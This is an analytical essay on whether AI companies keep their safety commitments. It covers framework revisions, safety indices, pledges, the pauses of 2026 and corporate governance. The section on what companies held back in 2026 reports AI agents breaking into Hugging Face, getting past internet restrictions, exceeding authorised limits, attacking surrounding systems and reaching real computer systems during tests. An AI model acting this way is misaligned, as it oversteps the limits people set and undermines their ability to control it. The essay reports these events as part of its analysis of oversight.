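Which percentage is more informative depends on whether a new promise makes up for a lost one. Counting them equally is hard to justify because Zhu includes promises of any strength, so an added "may consider" has the same weight as a deleted "will pause". A company can also spread one duty over five sentences and have it counted as five additions. Leaving out the additions is no better, because any measure of how much a framework now requires has to include its new requirements.

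It would make more sense to weigh each promise by how much harm it is likely to prevent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pause would prevent 100 units of harm if a company carried it out, and that ten new reporting duties together prevent 10 units. If there was a 5% chance that the company would have kept its promise to pause, the promise had an expected benefit of 5 units, and replacing it with the reporting duties is an improvement. At 20%, the expected benefit was 20 units, and the replacement is a loss. People who disagree about Anthropic's version 3.0 often disagree about this probability, which can't be determined by counting clauses.

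As published, the count doesn't show whether companies mainly loosened the clauses that could stop a product, as the erosion view predicts. Zhu sorted the commitments into categories, including what a company must do after a bad test result, but reported how often changes in each category were silent, not how often they weakened the commitments. The coding data are public, so someone else could work this out.

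### Whether companies hide the weakenings

On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance if the changes were independent (*p* = 0.022), but they aren't fully independent, because many come from the same revision and the same authors. The gap appeared in seven of the eight revisions, although for Anthropic's version 3.0 it was only two percentage points and was based on four strengthenings.

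The gap almost disappears on the lenient measure, which 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings meet. Companies seem to mention the general subject of a weakening about as often as that of a strengthening, but they are less likely to make clear that the commitment became weaker than that it became stronger. This is less serious than hiding the change, but it can still mislead. Google DeepMind, for example, announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions when one of them had become vaguer.

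Zhu considers two explanations from research on organisations. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, described how specialisation can prevent anyone in an organisation from seeing all of its small departures from the rules. The people who write a changelog might likewise record the changes they had in mind and miss the rest. This would explain why many changes go unmentioned, but not why weakenings go unmentioned more often. Meyer and Rowan's idea that organisations separate their formal rules from what they do fits that difference better. Zhu doesn't claim that anyone hid changes on purpose, since the people writing a changelog may just be more enthusiastic about the new measures.

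Critics who blame competition would expect companies to publicise what they add and say little about what they remove. The evidence for this is modest. Companies fully announced 38% of their additions and 26% of their removals, so most additions were not fully announced either. On the strict measure, 53% of changes to the consequences of a test result were silent, compared with 78% of changes to governance. The most demanding promises concern consequences, so a company that wanted to hide its retreats from them would probably show the opposite pattern. Zhu draws no conclusions from differences between categories.

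### How reliable the coding is

*Silent Revision* is a preprint by a single author, Zhu, and no other person coded the changes independently. Zhu wrote the coding rules, had a hypothesis about the result, and settled the disputed cases. Claude models helped with the first round of coding and carried out the reliability checks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study.

The models showed no obvious sign of favouring Anthropic. Of the 60 existing commitments that changed materially in version 3.0, 56 were classed in the final coding as weakened, removed or moved, and leaving Anthropic out of the study would lower the overall share from 75% to 67%. This doesn't rule out bias, because a neutral coder might have reached an even higher figure. Related models may also misread a sentence in the same way, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two people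 working separately.

The models agreed well on the substance of changes but poorly on whether companies had announced them. Zhu measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two Claude models that had not taken part in the earlier coding each checked a sample of 50 commitments. Their agreement with Zhu's codes was at least 0.94 on whether a change was material and 0.92 on what had happened to the commitment. It was only 0.59 and 0.60 on whether a change was announced, partly announced or silent. Krippendorff considers anything below 0.667 too low even for tentative conclusions.

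Nearly all of these disagreements were about whether a change was announced or only partly announced. The sample's strict rate was 58% under Zhu's codes and 52% and 55% under the other models', so the result doesn't depend much on the coder. The lenient rate changed more during the study, falling from 53% to 30% after Zhu re-examined 249 disputed cases, mostly because about 80 changes went from silent to partly announced. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. These corrections made the companies look better, which is some reassurance about Zhu's fairness, but they also show how much the lenient rate depends on the distinction between silent and partly announced changes.

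The finding that most altered commitments became weaker is therefore more reliable than any exact figure for how often companies did not mention their changes. It is also hard to say whether 64% is unusually high, because Zhu had no comparable figure for another industry. The closest earlier study covered more than a million privacy policies but did not compare the edits with companies' own accounts of them.

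### Grading the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues measured how good the frameworks were at a single point in time. They scored each of the twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, for 780 judgments in all. For each judgment, they published the score, the supporting quotations, their reasons and a suggested improvement, so readers can check the work.

Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of any of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The difference was largest for governance, where the best practices together scored 75% and the median was 20%. For example, most companies scored zero for having an executive responsible for risk, while Anthropic scored 75%.

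The 54% figure weakens the claim that stronger commitments are impractical, because at least one company had already put each of those practices in writing. But a written commitment doesn't prove that a company can keep it, as Anthropic's reversal on pausing shows.

Their scores also go out of date. They graded Anthropic before version 3.0, so the 34% describes a framework the company has since replaced. Zhu suggests that researchers should state which version they scored and rescore the framework after each revision. Until someone scores version 3.0 on these criteria, it isn't clear whether its new reporting duties outweigh the loss of the pause commitment.

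### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute grades companies more broadly. Its July 2026 *AI Safety Index* has 37 indicators in six areas, and safety frameworks are one of those areas. The overall score is the average of the six area scores, on the American scale where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0. The table compares the July 2026 scores with those from the two 2025 editions. The earliest scores come from the institute's July 2025 scorecard.

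| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.64) | C+ | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | C (2.10) | C+ | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | C− (1.76) | C | C (2.01) |
| Meta | D (1.06) | D | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F (0.62) | D | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | D− | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D (1.23) | D | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | F (0.37) | D | F (0.47) |
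| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F (0.33) |

Six of the seven companies in both July editions scored higher in 2026 than in 2025. Yet the reviewers said in 2026 that the four leading companies had weakened or voided their pledges to pause. Scores can rise despite this because a pause pledge is a small part of one of the six areas, and a company can make up the lost points elsewhere. OpenAI, for example, scored highest in risk assessment in 2026 because of its broader tests and its work with outside testers.

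Small changes in these scores don't mean much. The reviewers decide for themselves how to weigh the indicators, they don't all grade every area, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential. The panel's membership also changed slightly in 2026. If seven reviewers each gave a company 2.0, and someone who would give it 1.3 replaced one of them, the average would fall to 1.9 even though the company had done nothing different. DeepSeek went from F to D and back to F within a year, which may reflect the grading as much as the company's conduct.

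The institute also changed its indicators in 2026, adding one on how companies respond to serious incidents and another on military use, both in the current harms area. These additions could have lowered a company's score without any change in its behaviour, but they can't explain xAI's fall of 0.58. xAI's current harms score would have had to drop by about 3.5 points, nearly the whole scale, to cause that fall alone, because each area counts for a sixth of the total. For the first time, xAI also didn't return the institute's survey, so part of its fall may reflect how little it disclosed.

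The institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish a company with poor safety practices from one that publishes little about them. It also has to assume that companies' official reports are true. Mistral told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls. This may be a fair complaint about some indicators, but it hardly explains why Mistral hasn't published a safety framework.

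The index and the study by Stelling and colleagues both put Anthropic first on frameworks, but this is closer to one finding than two because the assessments are not fully independent. The institute took its framework indicators from SaferAI, where Stelling and colleagues did their work, and also used SaferAI's evidence, although the institute's own reviewers decided the grades.

### Grading openness

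The longest series with numerical scores measures how much companies disclose about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including training data, computing power, risks and use by customers. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Unlike Zhu's preprint, the study has since appeared in a journal, *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (2026).

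Both the rise and the fall in scores partly reflect changes in method. In 2023 the researchers used only already public information. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, and many supplied facts they had never published, which accounts for much of the improvement. In 2025 the researchers replaced the set of 100 indicators and graded four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which shared the lowest score of 14. They also made several indicators harder to meet, according to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had stated from the start that the indicators would change with the technology. These changes keep the index relevant but make it worse at measuring trends.

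Several companies that were already in the index also lost points, so the new companies don't fully explain the decline. Between 2024 and 2025, Mistral fell by 37 points, Meta by 29, OpenAI by 14, Google by 6, Anthropic by 5 and Amazon by 2. Stricter indicators could account for the smaller falls, but they are a less convincing explanation for Meta, which faced the same questions as the others and went from first to last among the six companies graded in all three years. Mistral and Anthropic also didn't submit reports in 2025, so the researchers looked for the information themselves and may have missed some that the companies would have provided.

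Comparing one disclosure at a time avoids most of these problems. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions behind its flagship model in 2024 but not in 2025. The company became less open on these points regardless of any changes to the index, even though its total score was much higher in 2025 than in 2023.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the 2025 index. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. IBM scored 95, so much fuller disclosure seems possible, at least for a company that sells mainly to other businesses.

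## Whether companies did what they promised

Whether a company keeps its promises is a separate question from how strong its safety framework is or how much it discloses about its models. The most systematic check of companies' conduct covers the White House pledges of 2023, the first promises that the leading companies made as a group.

### The White House pledges

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all sixteen companies that signed the commitments, including Apple, which joined in July 2024. It split the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the pledges. The pledge on risks to society, for example, became four indicators: whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children.

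A company earned a point if its own published material showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76%), and the whole group settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, while Apple came last with four points (13%). The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 45%. Both groups had more than fifteen months to publish evidence, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group scored higher because the pledges fitted its business better. If they are right, the scores partly reflect what the companies would have done without a pledge.

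Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven companies scored zero. The pledge to reward outsiders for reporting flaws had the second lowest average, at 34%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, which they did through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%, but half of them made no models that generate these, and most of that half met the pledge without doing anything. The eight that did averaged 84%.

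These scores measure published proof, which isn't the same as compliance. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had released themselves by 31 December 2024, not leaks or journalism. A company that guarded its weights well but published nothing about it would score zero, while one that published a good description of controls its staff ignored would get full marks. This matters most for security, where companies have good reasons to keep quiet, so the 17% is weak evidence that they protected their weights badly.

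The scoring was also generous in places. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents some abuse from being detected. Wang and colleagues gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company's other actions worked against the commitment. They had little choice, since the White House never specified what counted as protecting children.

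Almost eighteen months after signing, the company with the best score still lacked public proof for a sixth of what it had promised. That is a poor result for pledges the companies said they would act on immediately. The scores don't show whether conduct was getting better or worse, because nobody has repeated the scoring with later evidence.

### The Seoul pledges

In the Seoul pledges of 2024, each company made an easily checked promise to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four companies later joined the original sixteen, and *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve frameworks, so 60% of the signatories had published one by the end of 2025, some of them late.

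METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which is updated over time, lists six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight companies that did not keep the commitment, including all three Chinese signatories.

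Publishing a document was the easiest part of the Seoul pledges. Companies also promised to hold back any model that was too risky by their own thresholds. No comparable count exists of how many kept that harder promise, and one would be difficult to make, because Stelling and colleagues found the frameworks too vague for outsiders to determine whether companies had kept their commitments. If a company never published thresholds, it is even harder to show that it broke the promise, because there is nothing to compare its models with.

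### Promises the companies missed

OpenAI made the best-known broken promise in July 2023. It said it would dedicate 20% of the computing power it had secured to date, over four years, to a new team working on superalignment, the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. The words "to date" made the promise smaller than it sounded. If OpenAI had secured 100 units by then, it owed the team 20 units in total, or an average of 5 a year, however much more it bought later.

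Fortune reported in May 2024, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to its promised share of computing power and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team, resigned that month and said publicly that it had sometimes struggled for computing power. Altman agreed with Leike that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. OpenAI closed the team at about the same time. Altman did not dispute the shortfall but gave no figures, and OpenAI has not published how much computing power the team received, so the evidence comes from former insiders.

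It is easier to establish whether companies published safety reports on time, because anyone can compare the dates. In the White House pledges, companies promised to publish reports on significant new models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a model card, its version of a system card, about three weeks later. Google said the first release was experimental. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was keeping them and that outside testers had examined the model. Google may well have done the testing, but it didn't publish the model card until people had been using the model for weeks.

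OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 with no system card, and told TechCrunch that the model didn't need one because it wasn't a frontier model. This reading of the pledge is defensible, because the original White House text covered only models more powerful than any then available, and the later version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. This reading also lets the company decide which of its products the pledge covers.

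xAI never signed the White House pledges but did sign the Seoul ones. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report and published a model card in August. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to the company, said in the meantime that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI had also missed its own deadline of May 2025 for turning its draft safety framework into a final one, which it published three months late.

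Reports about rushed testing are harder to judge. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers just days to examine new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness. It had never promised a minimum number of days, so the shorter testing time broke no commitment. Faster tests can be just as good, but some dangerous abilities only show up after testers have worked with a model for a while, and automation doesn't obviously help find those.

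The clearest case at Anthropic is its 2023 promise, since dropped, to define the tests for the next safety level in advance. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections in May 2025 without having published the early-warning tests for ASL-4. A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to its October 2024 revision. Anthropic later added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4.

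Both replies are accurate. Anthropic complied with the policy in force on the day of the release, but it didn't do what it had promised in 2023. The case is a real example, on a smaller scale, of what happened in the Alder example. People will find few breaches if they judge a company only against its current policy or wait for it to admit one.

None of these shortfalls caused any known harm. Most involved late or missing documents, which the companies usually produced eventually. The shortfall on the computing pledge is more serious, because that pledge is the only one here that required a company to give up something scarce.

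### What companies held back in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI held back training runs and models on a larger scale than they had disclosed before, often when no published promise required it.

*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post by Tech Trenches, quotes Amodei as writing in October that Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release from February to June, and that it probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic removed the pause commitment from its policy in the same month that the hold began. According to the same post, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos despite the hold, on the day in April when Anthropic announced the model.

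OpenAI began restricting its model development after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company said it had immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then reviewed the work case by case before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August.

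Concerns about Astra caused another part of the slowdown. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that the model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks, and stopped any work on it that didn't meet stricter controls. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating and said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but its safeguards were now good enough. It began the release on 3 September, less than four weeks after its initial assessment.

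OpenAI had two more setbacks in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent had got past restrictions on internet access during training, and that the company was pausing other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools. Days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI confirmed in November that it had held the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The first Astra's good results evidently didn't carry over to this version. At the start of September, OpenAI had called the first Astra its most aligned model to date, and reported that it made no attempt to attack surrounding systems in tests where an older model did so 56% of the time.

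Anthropic was slower to disclose its own problems. When OpenAI announced its pause, Anthropic said its safeguards prevented behaviour that might call for one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Less than two weeks later, it announced that it had stopped outside cybersecurity tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, because its models had reached real computer systems during tests. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that Anthropic's later share-sale filing blamed an error that had left a test environment connected to the internet. The filing also said some of the sessions lasted between 10 and 34 hours.

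The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and they could return only once their teams met set security criteria, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime. The transfers began in April, as Fortune (2026) reported, so they were not just a response to the bad publicity of the summer.

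In Anthropic's last step of the year, Amodei announced in an essay on 30 November that the company had moved the start of a new model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that he wanted the time mainly to secure the model's weights and improve its alignment. He also announced a 14-day wait before new models assist AI research, with an exemption for work on safety, alignment and security.

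| Company | What it held back | When | What prompted it, by the company's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | General release of Mythos | February to June | The model's dangerous abilities |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks in the summer | The Hugging Face break-in |
| OpenAI | Its largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The break-in, and signs that Astra might be Critical |
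| OpenAI | Parts of Astra's development and release | From 7 August to early September | Signs that Astra might be Critical |
| Anthropic | Riskier training environments and outside cyber tests | Several weeks in the summer | Models reaching real systems during tests |
| OpenAI | Work in which its most capable models use tools | From September | An agent getting past internet restrictions |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | From September | Not yet meeting safety standards |
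| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | November to January 2027 | No specific incident |
| Anthropic | Use of new models in capability research | 14 days after training | No specific incident |

Anthropic had also held back the general release of some newer models by November while it improved its defences against misuse.

### How voluntary the restraint was

OpenAI's published Preparedness Framework requires safeguards on Critical models even during development, so work on Astra without those safeguards had to wait. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* also describes OpenAI's steps as following the framework's rules. This may be the best example yet of a safety framework working as intended, because a company tested a model, found that it might have crossed a threshold, and stopped the work that lacked the required safeguards.

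The two-week pause followed the break-in, but OpenAI's rules did not prescribe a pause of that kind or length. Altman nevertheless presented it as keeping a commitment to step in when capabilities outpace safety, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. A promise that general is easy for OpenAI to keep because the company decides when the condition applies.

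Anthropic had no such rule to follow, since its policy now required a delay only in a few competitive situations. Because its restraint was voluntary, it is better evidence of what the company's leaders want than compliance with a rule would have been, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would keep a difficult commitment.

### What the restraint cost

OpenAI says its security work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure. Amodei called a six-week delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. A company would probably lose less than that, because its researchers can use the time to improve the design of the training run or get more out of existing models.

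Investors did not seem worried. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This doesn't prove that the delay cost Anthropic nothing, because, as Tech Trenches points out, the stock was joining a major set of indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy it. The blog's stronger point is that Anthropic kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models in November. The delay affected a training run whose results customers wouldn't have seen for months.

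By that standard, Mythos is the more convincing sacrifice. Anthropic had a finished model that, by Amodei's account, was ahead of its rivals, and kept it from most customers for about four months. Its motives are still hard to isolate. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, but adds that circumstances sometimes force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious from outside.

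The share-sale filing offers a partial check. Anthropic filed it on 26 October, more than three weeks before the shares began trading, and disclosed that it had delayed pretraining for over a month to protect the weights from theft. It warned that such delays could cost it revenue and leave it behind competitors. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal consequences, which is why even Tech Trenches believes that something really changed. But the law would punish Anthropic only for describing the delay falsely. Anthropic could have cut the delay short the next day without breaking any promise to the public.

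The same filing gave investors reasons to doubt that the restraint would last. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets it to mean that Anthropic will bring in embedded evaluators on its own but leave the rest of the slowdown to industry-wide action, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI. A month later, Amodei announced the 14-day wait, which goes slightly further than that reading suggests. The wait is still a small concession from a company that tells investors its future depends on the research it is delaying.

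### Which view the restraint fits

The summer pauses don't help much in choosing between the three views, because people who hold any of them would have predicted roughly what happened. Defenders of the revised frameworks expect companies to stop when they find a concrete danger, and OpenAI did. Critics who blame competition expect strong action only after an outside shock, and the break-in was one. People who stress enforcement can point out that another company was the victim, and that regulators and politicians were paying close attention.

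Critics have more trouble explaining Mythos and the pretraining delay. Anthropic began to hold Mythos back months before the Hugging Face break-in, and Amodei says that no incident prompted the later delay. If competition reliably pushed companies to take every advantage, neither should have happened. A critic can answer that Anthropic was ahead at the time, or that it was about to sell shares to the public and would benefit from a reputation for caution. Those motives are plausible, but if restraint and haste both count as signs of commercial pressure, nothing a company does could disprove the critics' account.

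The events of 2026 better support the enforcement view on the question of who decided. Apart from the rule on Critical models, the companies chose when to stop, what to exempt and when they had done enough. OpenAI restarted its largest run when it judged that its own new requirements were in place. Anthropic will begin pretraining when it is satisfied with its own progress. So far these choices look reasonable, but a less careful company could have used the same freedom to announce a pause that changed nothing.

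January 2027 will be a modest test of Anthropic's restraint. Amodei has said that he will extend the delay if the safety work isn't ready. If he did so while a rival was pulling ahead, that would be strong evidence that the company's restraint doesn't depend on its lead. If training starts on time, outsiders would have no way to tell whether the work went well or the company grew impatient.

### What an auditor would need

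A training run's delay is the time between when it started and when it would otherwise have started. Outsiders can't see either date, as Tech Trenches complains, and even an auditor who saw the planned and actual start dates could misjudge how much of the delay was due to safety. Suppose a company plans to start training on 10 November, then announces a six-week delay for safety and starts on 22 December. If its supplier would not have delivered the chips before 15 December anyway, safety accounts for at most one of those six weeks.

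An auditor would therefore need dated plans from before the decision, such as budgets, chip reservations and board papers, and evidence that the run could have gone ahead on the original date. Usage records for the computing clusters would show whether the company held off on the run or continued much the same work under another name. They would also show what the chips were used for instead, which is the best guide to what the company gave up by delaying.

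The auditor would also need to know the conditions for resuming work in advance, because otherwise the company could resume whenever it said it was satisfied. Anthropic did something like this when it set exit criteria for its reassigned engineers. For a training run, the equivalent would be a list of security and alignment conditions, written at the start and checked by someone outside the company.

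The 14-day wait is a different problem, because the model already exists and staff may use it for some purposes but not others. An auditor would need a log of every job that used the new model in those two weeks, and a rule for deciding which jobs were allowed. A tool that finds bugs in training code helps both safety and capability researchers, so applying the rule would take judgement. Amodei suggests that an embedded evaluator could make those judgements, but Tech Trenches found no statement in his essay that anyone will check the log.

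AI companies have already given outside researchers some of this access. METR's researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, reviewing internal data and interviewing staff about how fast its AI was improving. They were there around the time Anthropic decided to delay pretraining, but their job was to measure progress. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Thezvi says that embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI have not received the full employee-like access the companies promised, partly to protect the companies' intellectual property.

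An auditor bound by confidentiality could still publish a short verdict, for example on when a run was ready, when it started and whether the company delayed it for the stated reason. That would reveal little to competitors. The company would also have to let the auditor publish an unfavourable verdict, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has offered to do for any of the delays of 2026.

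## Whether company structures and safety teams have held

Executives decided to hold back training and models in 2026. If they had wanted to press ahead, someone else would have needed the power to stop them. OpenAI and Anthropic have both created bodies with some such power, and a good test of each is whether it has ever stopped or changed a decision that management wanted. An unused power can still have some effect, because managers may drop plans they expect a board to reject. But outsiders can't see that happen, and an unused power may not work when someone tries to use it.

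### OpenAI's non-profit board

OpenAI began as a non-profit with no shareholders. By 2019 it needed more money for computing power than donors would provide, so it created a for-profit subsidiary and capped what investors could earn from it. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in. Anything above the caps would go to the non-profit, whose board controlled the subsidiary and owed its duty to OpenAI's mission.

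On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars but had no vote on the dismissal. It offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless the directors resigned. Many employees stood to make money from a planned share sale, which the crisis had put in doubt. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

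The board therefore overruled management once, for less than a week. Nobody disputed its legal power to dismiss Altman, but it lost because the staff and Microsoft could have left it in charge of an almost empty company. The case is less relevant to safety than people often assume. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that it came from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

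Another weakness of the board was its lack of information. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that in 2022 the board learned from Twitter that ChatGPT had been released, which would have left it no chance to object beforehand.

### The 2025 conversion

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit subsidiary into a public benefit corporation in which the non-profit would own shares but give up control. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charities and could have challenged the plan in court. Former employees and charities campaigned against it, and Elon Musk, a co-founder who had fallen out with the company, was suing OpenAI. In May 2025, after talks with both attorneys general, OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control.

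OpenAI's reversal of its plan to end the non-profit's control of the company is the clearest case of anyone making its management give up a major plan for good. The pressure came mostly from outside, and the non-profit's own board had supported giving up control. This is a strong example for people who think promises need an outside enforcer, but it concerned who owns and runs the company, and no official has yet forced OpenAI to hold back a model.

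OpenAI completed the conversion in October 2025. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and the right to more shares if the company's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft received about 27%. The conversion also removed the caps on returns, under which nearly all gains beyond a very high level would have gone to the non-profit. Now roughly three-quarters of any gain goes to other shareholders, before counting the foundation's right to extra shares.

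The foundation still appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Delaware's attorney general also set conditions before agreeing not to object, and California's obtained similar ones:

- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must disregard shareholders' financial interests.
- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the foundation. It can require safeguards or halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
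- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's, though he can attend the company's board meetings.
- Within a year, at least two of the foundation's directors, including that chair, must not also be directors of the company.
- OpenAI must give advance notice of significant changes to its governance.

The first condition is stricter than the ordinary law on public benefit corporations, which lets directors balance profit against the public purpose. The fourth is weak because almost the same people sat on both boards when the conversion took effect, and two independent members can't outvote the rest. If the company's directors approve a risky release, most of the people who could remove them are those same directors.

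The committee is therefore the most important internal check. OpenAI created it in May 2024 with Altman as a member. He left that September, when OpenAI made the committee independent under Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, and gave it power to delay releases. Kolter told the Associated Press in 2025 that the committee could ask for a delay until OpenAI had put certain safeguards in place. Citing confidentiality, he declined to say whether it had ever halted or required changes to a release. The delays to Astra in 2026 don't show whether it has, because Altman publicly supported slowing down.

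### The wording of the missions

OpenAI has changed the mission it states in its tax filings, which American non-profits have to make public. In the filing for 2023, OpenAI said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return." In the filing for 2024, it dropped both "safely" and the phrase about financial return, and said its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity".

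The shorter mission statement in OpenAI's tax filing closely follows its 2018 Charter, so the company didn't invent the wording for its conversion. Critics have focused on the removal of the word "safely", but the conditions on safety bind OpenAI's directors more tightly than that word in a tax filing would. The removal of the phrase about being unconstrained by a need to generate financial return is more informative. A company that owes its shareholders a return can't truthfully make that claim, so the change brought the filing into line with what OpenAI had already become.

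Anthropic's stated purpose has changed much less. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) compared its incorporation documents and found that in 2021 the company promised to develop AI responsibly for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions up to 2024 refer to "the long term benefit of humanity", and Anthropic used almost the same words when it went public. Neither wording specifies how much profit the company should give up for that benefit.

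### Anthropic's trust before the listing

Anthropic's main protection against commercial pressure is its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors. The trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. The trust holds a single Class T share, which pays nothing and which the trustees can't sell.

*Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the arrangement just before the company went public. The board had seven seats. Ordinary shareholders had elected Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and investors with preferred shares had elected one director. The trust could fill the other four, which gave it a majority on paper.

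In practice, the board had only three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, because one of the trust's directors resigned in May 2026 and the trust had not replaced him by early October. The chief executive could break a tied vote unless he had a conflict of interest. For more than four months, then, the trust's directors couldn't have outvoted management's side on most questions. The trustees could have changed this at any time by filling the seat.

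The rules for changing the trust were harder to establish. Anthropic said in 2023 that a sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. It described this as a failsafe for an experimental structure and said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but it didn't publish the percentages. loops found no such override in the company's certificate of incorporation and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement. That agreement was still private in October 2026, as was a separate voting agreement that might limit which directors the trust can choose.

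Without those documents, outsiders couldn't tell how independent the trust was. A few large investors might have been able to remove its powers if a supermajority meant 60%, but almost any sizeable shareholder could have blocked this if it meant 95%.

### What the prospectus changed

In June, Anthropic sent regulators a confidential draft of its share-sale documents and announced that it had done so. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), appeared on 26 October and describes the company's governance as "novel". The shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that Tech Trenches put at $81 billion.

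Under the prospectus, Anthropic has five classes of shares. The public buys Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Strategic partners mostly hold Class N shares, which have no vote except where the law requires one. The trust keeps its Class T share, and employees other than the founders receive Class E shares, which carry votes only on limited matters.

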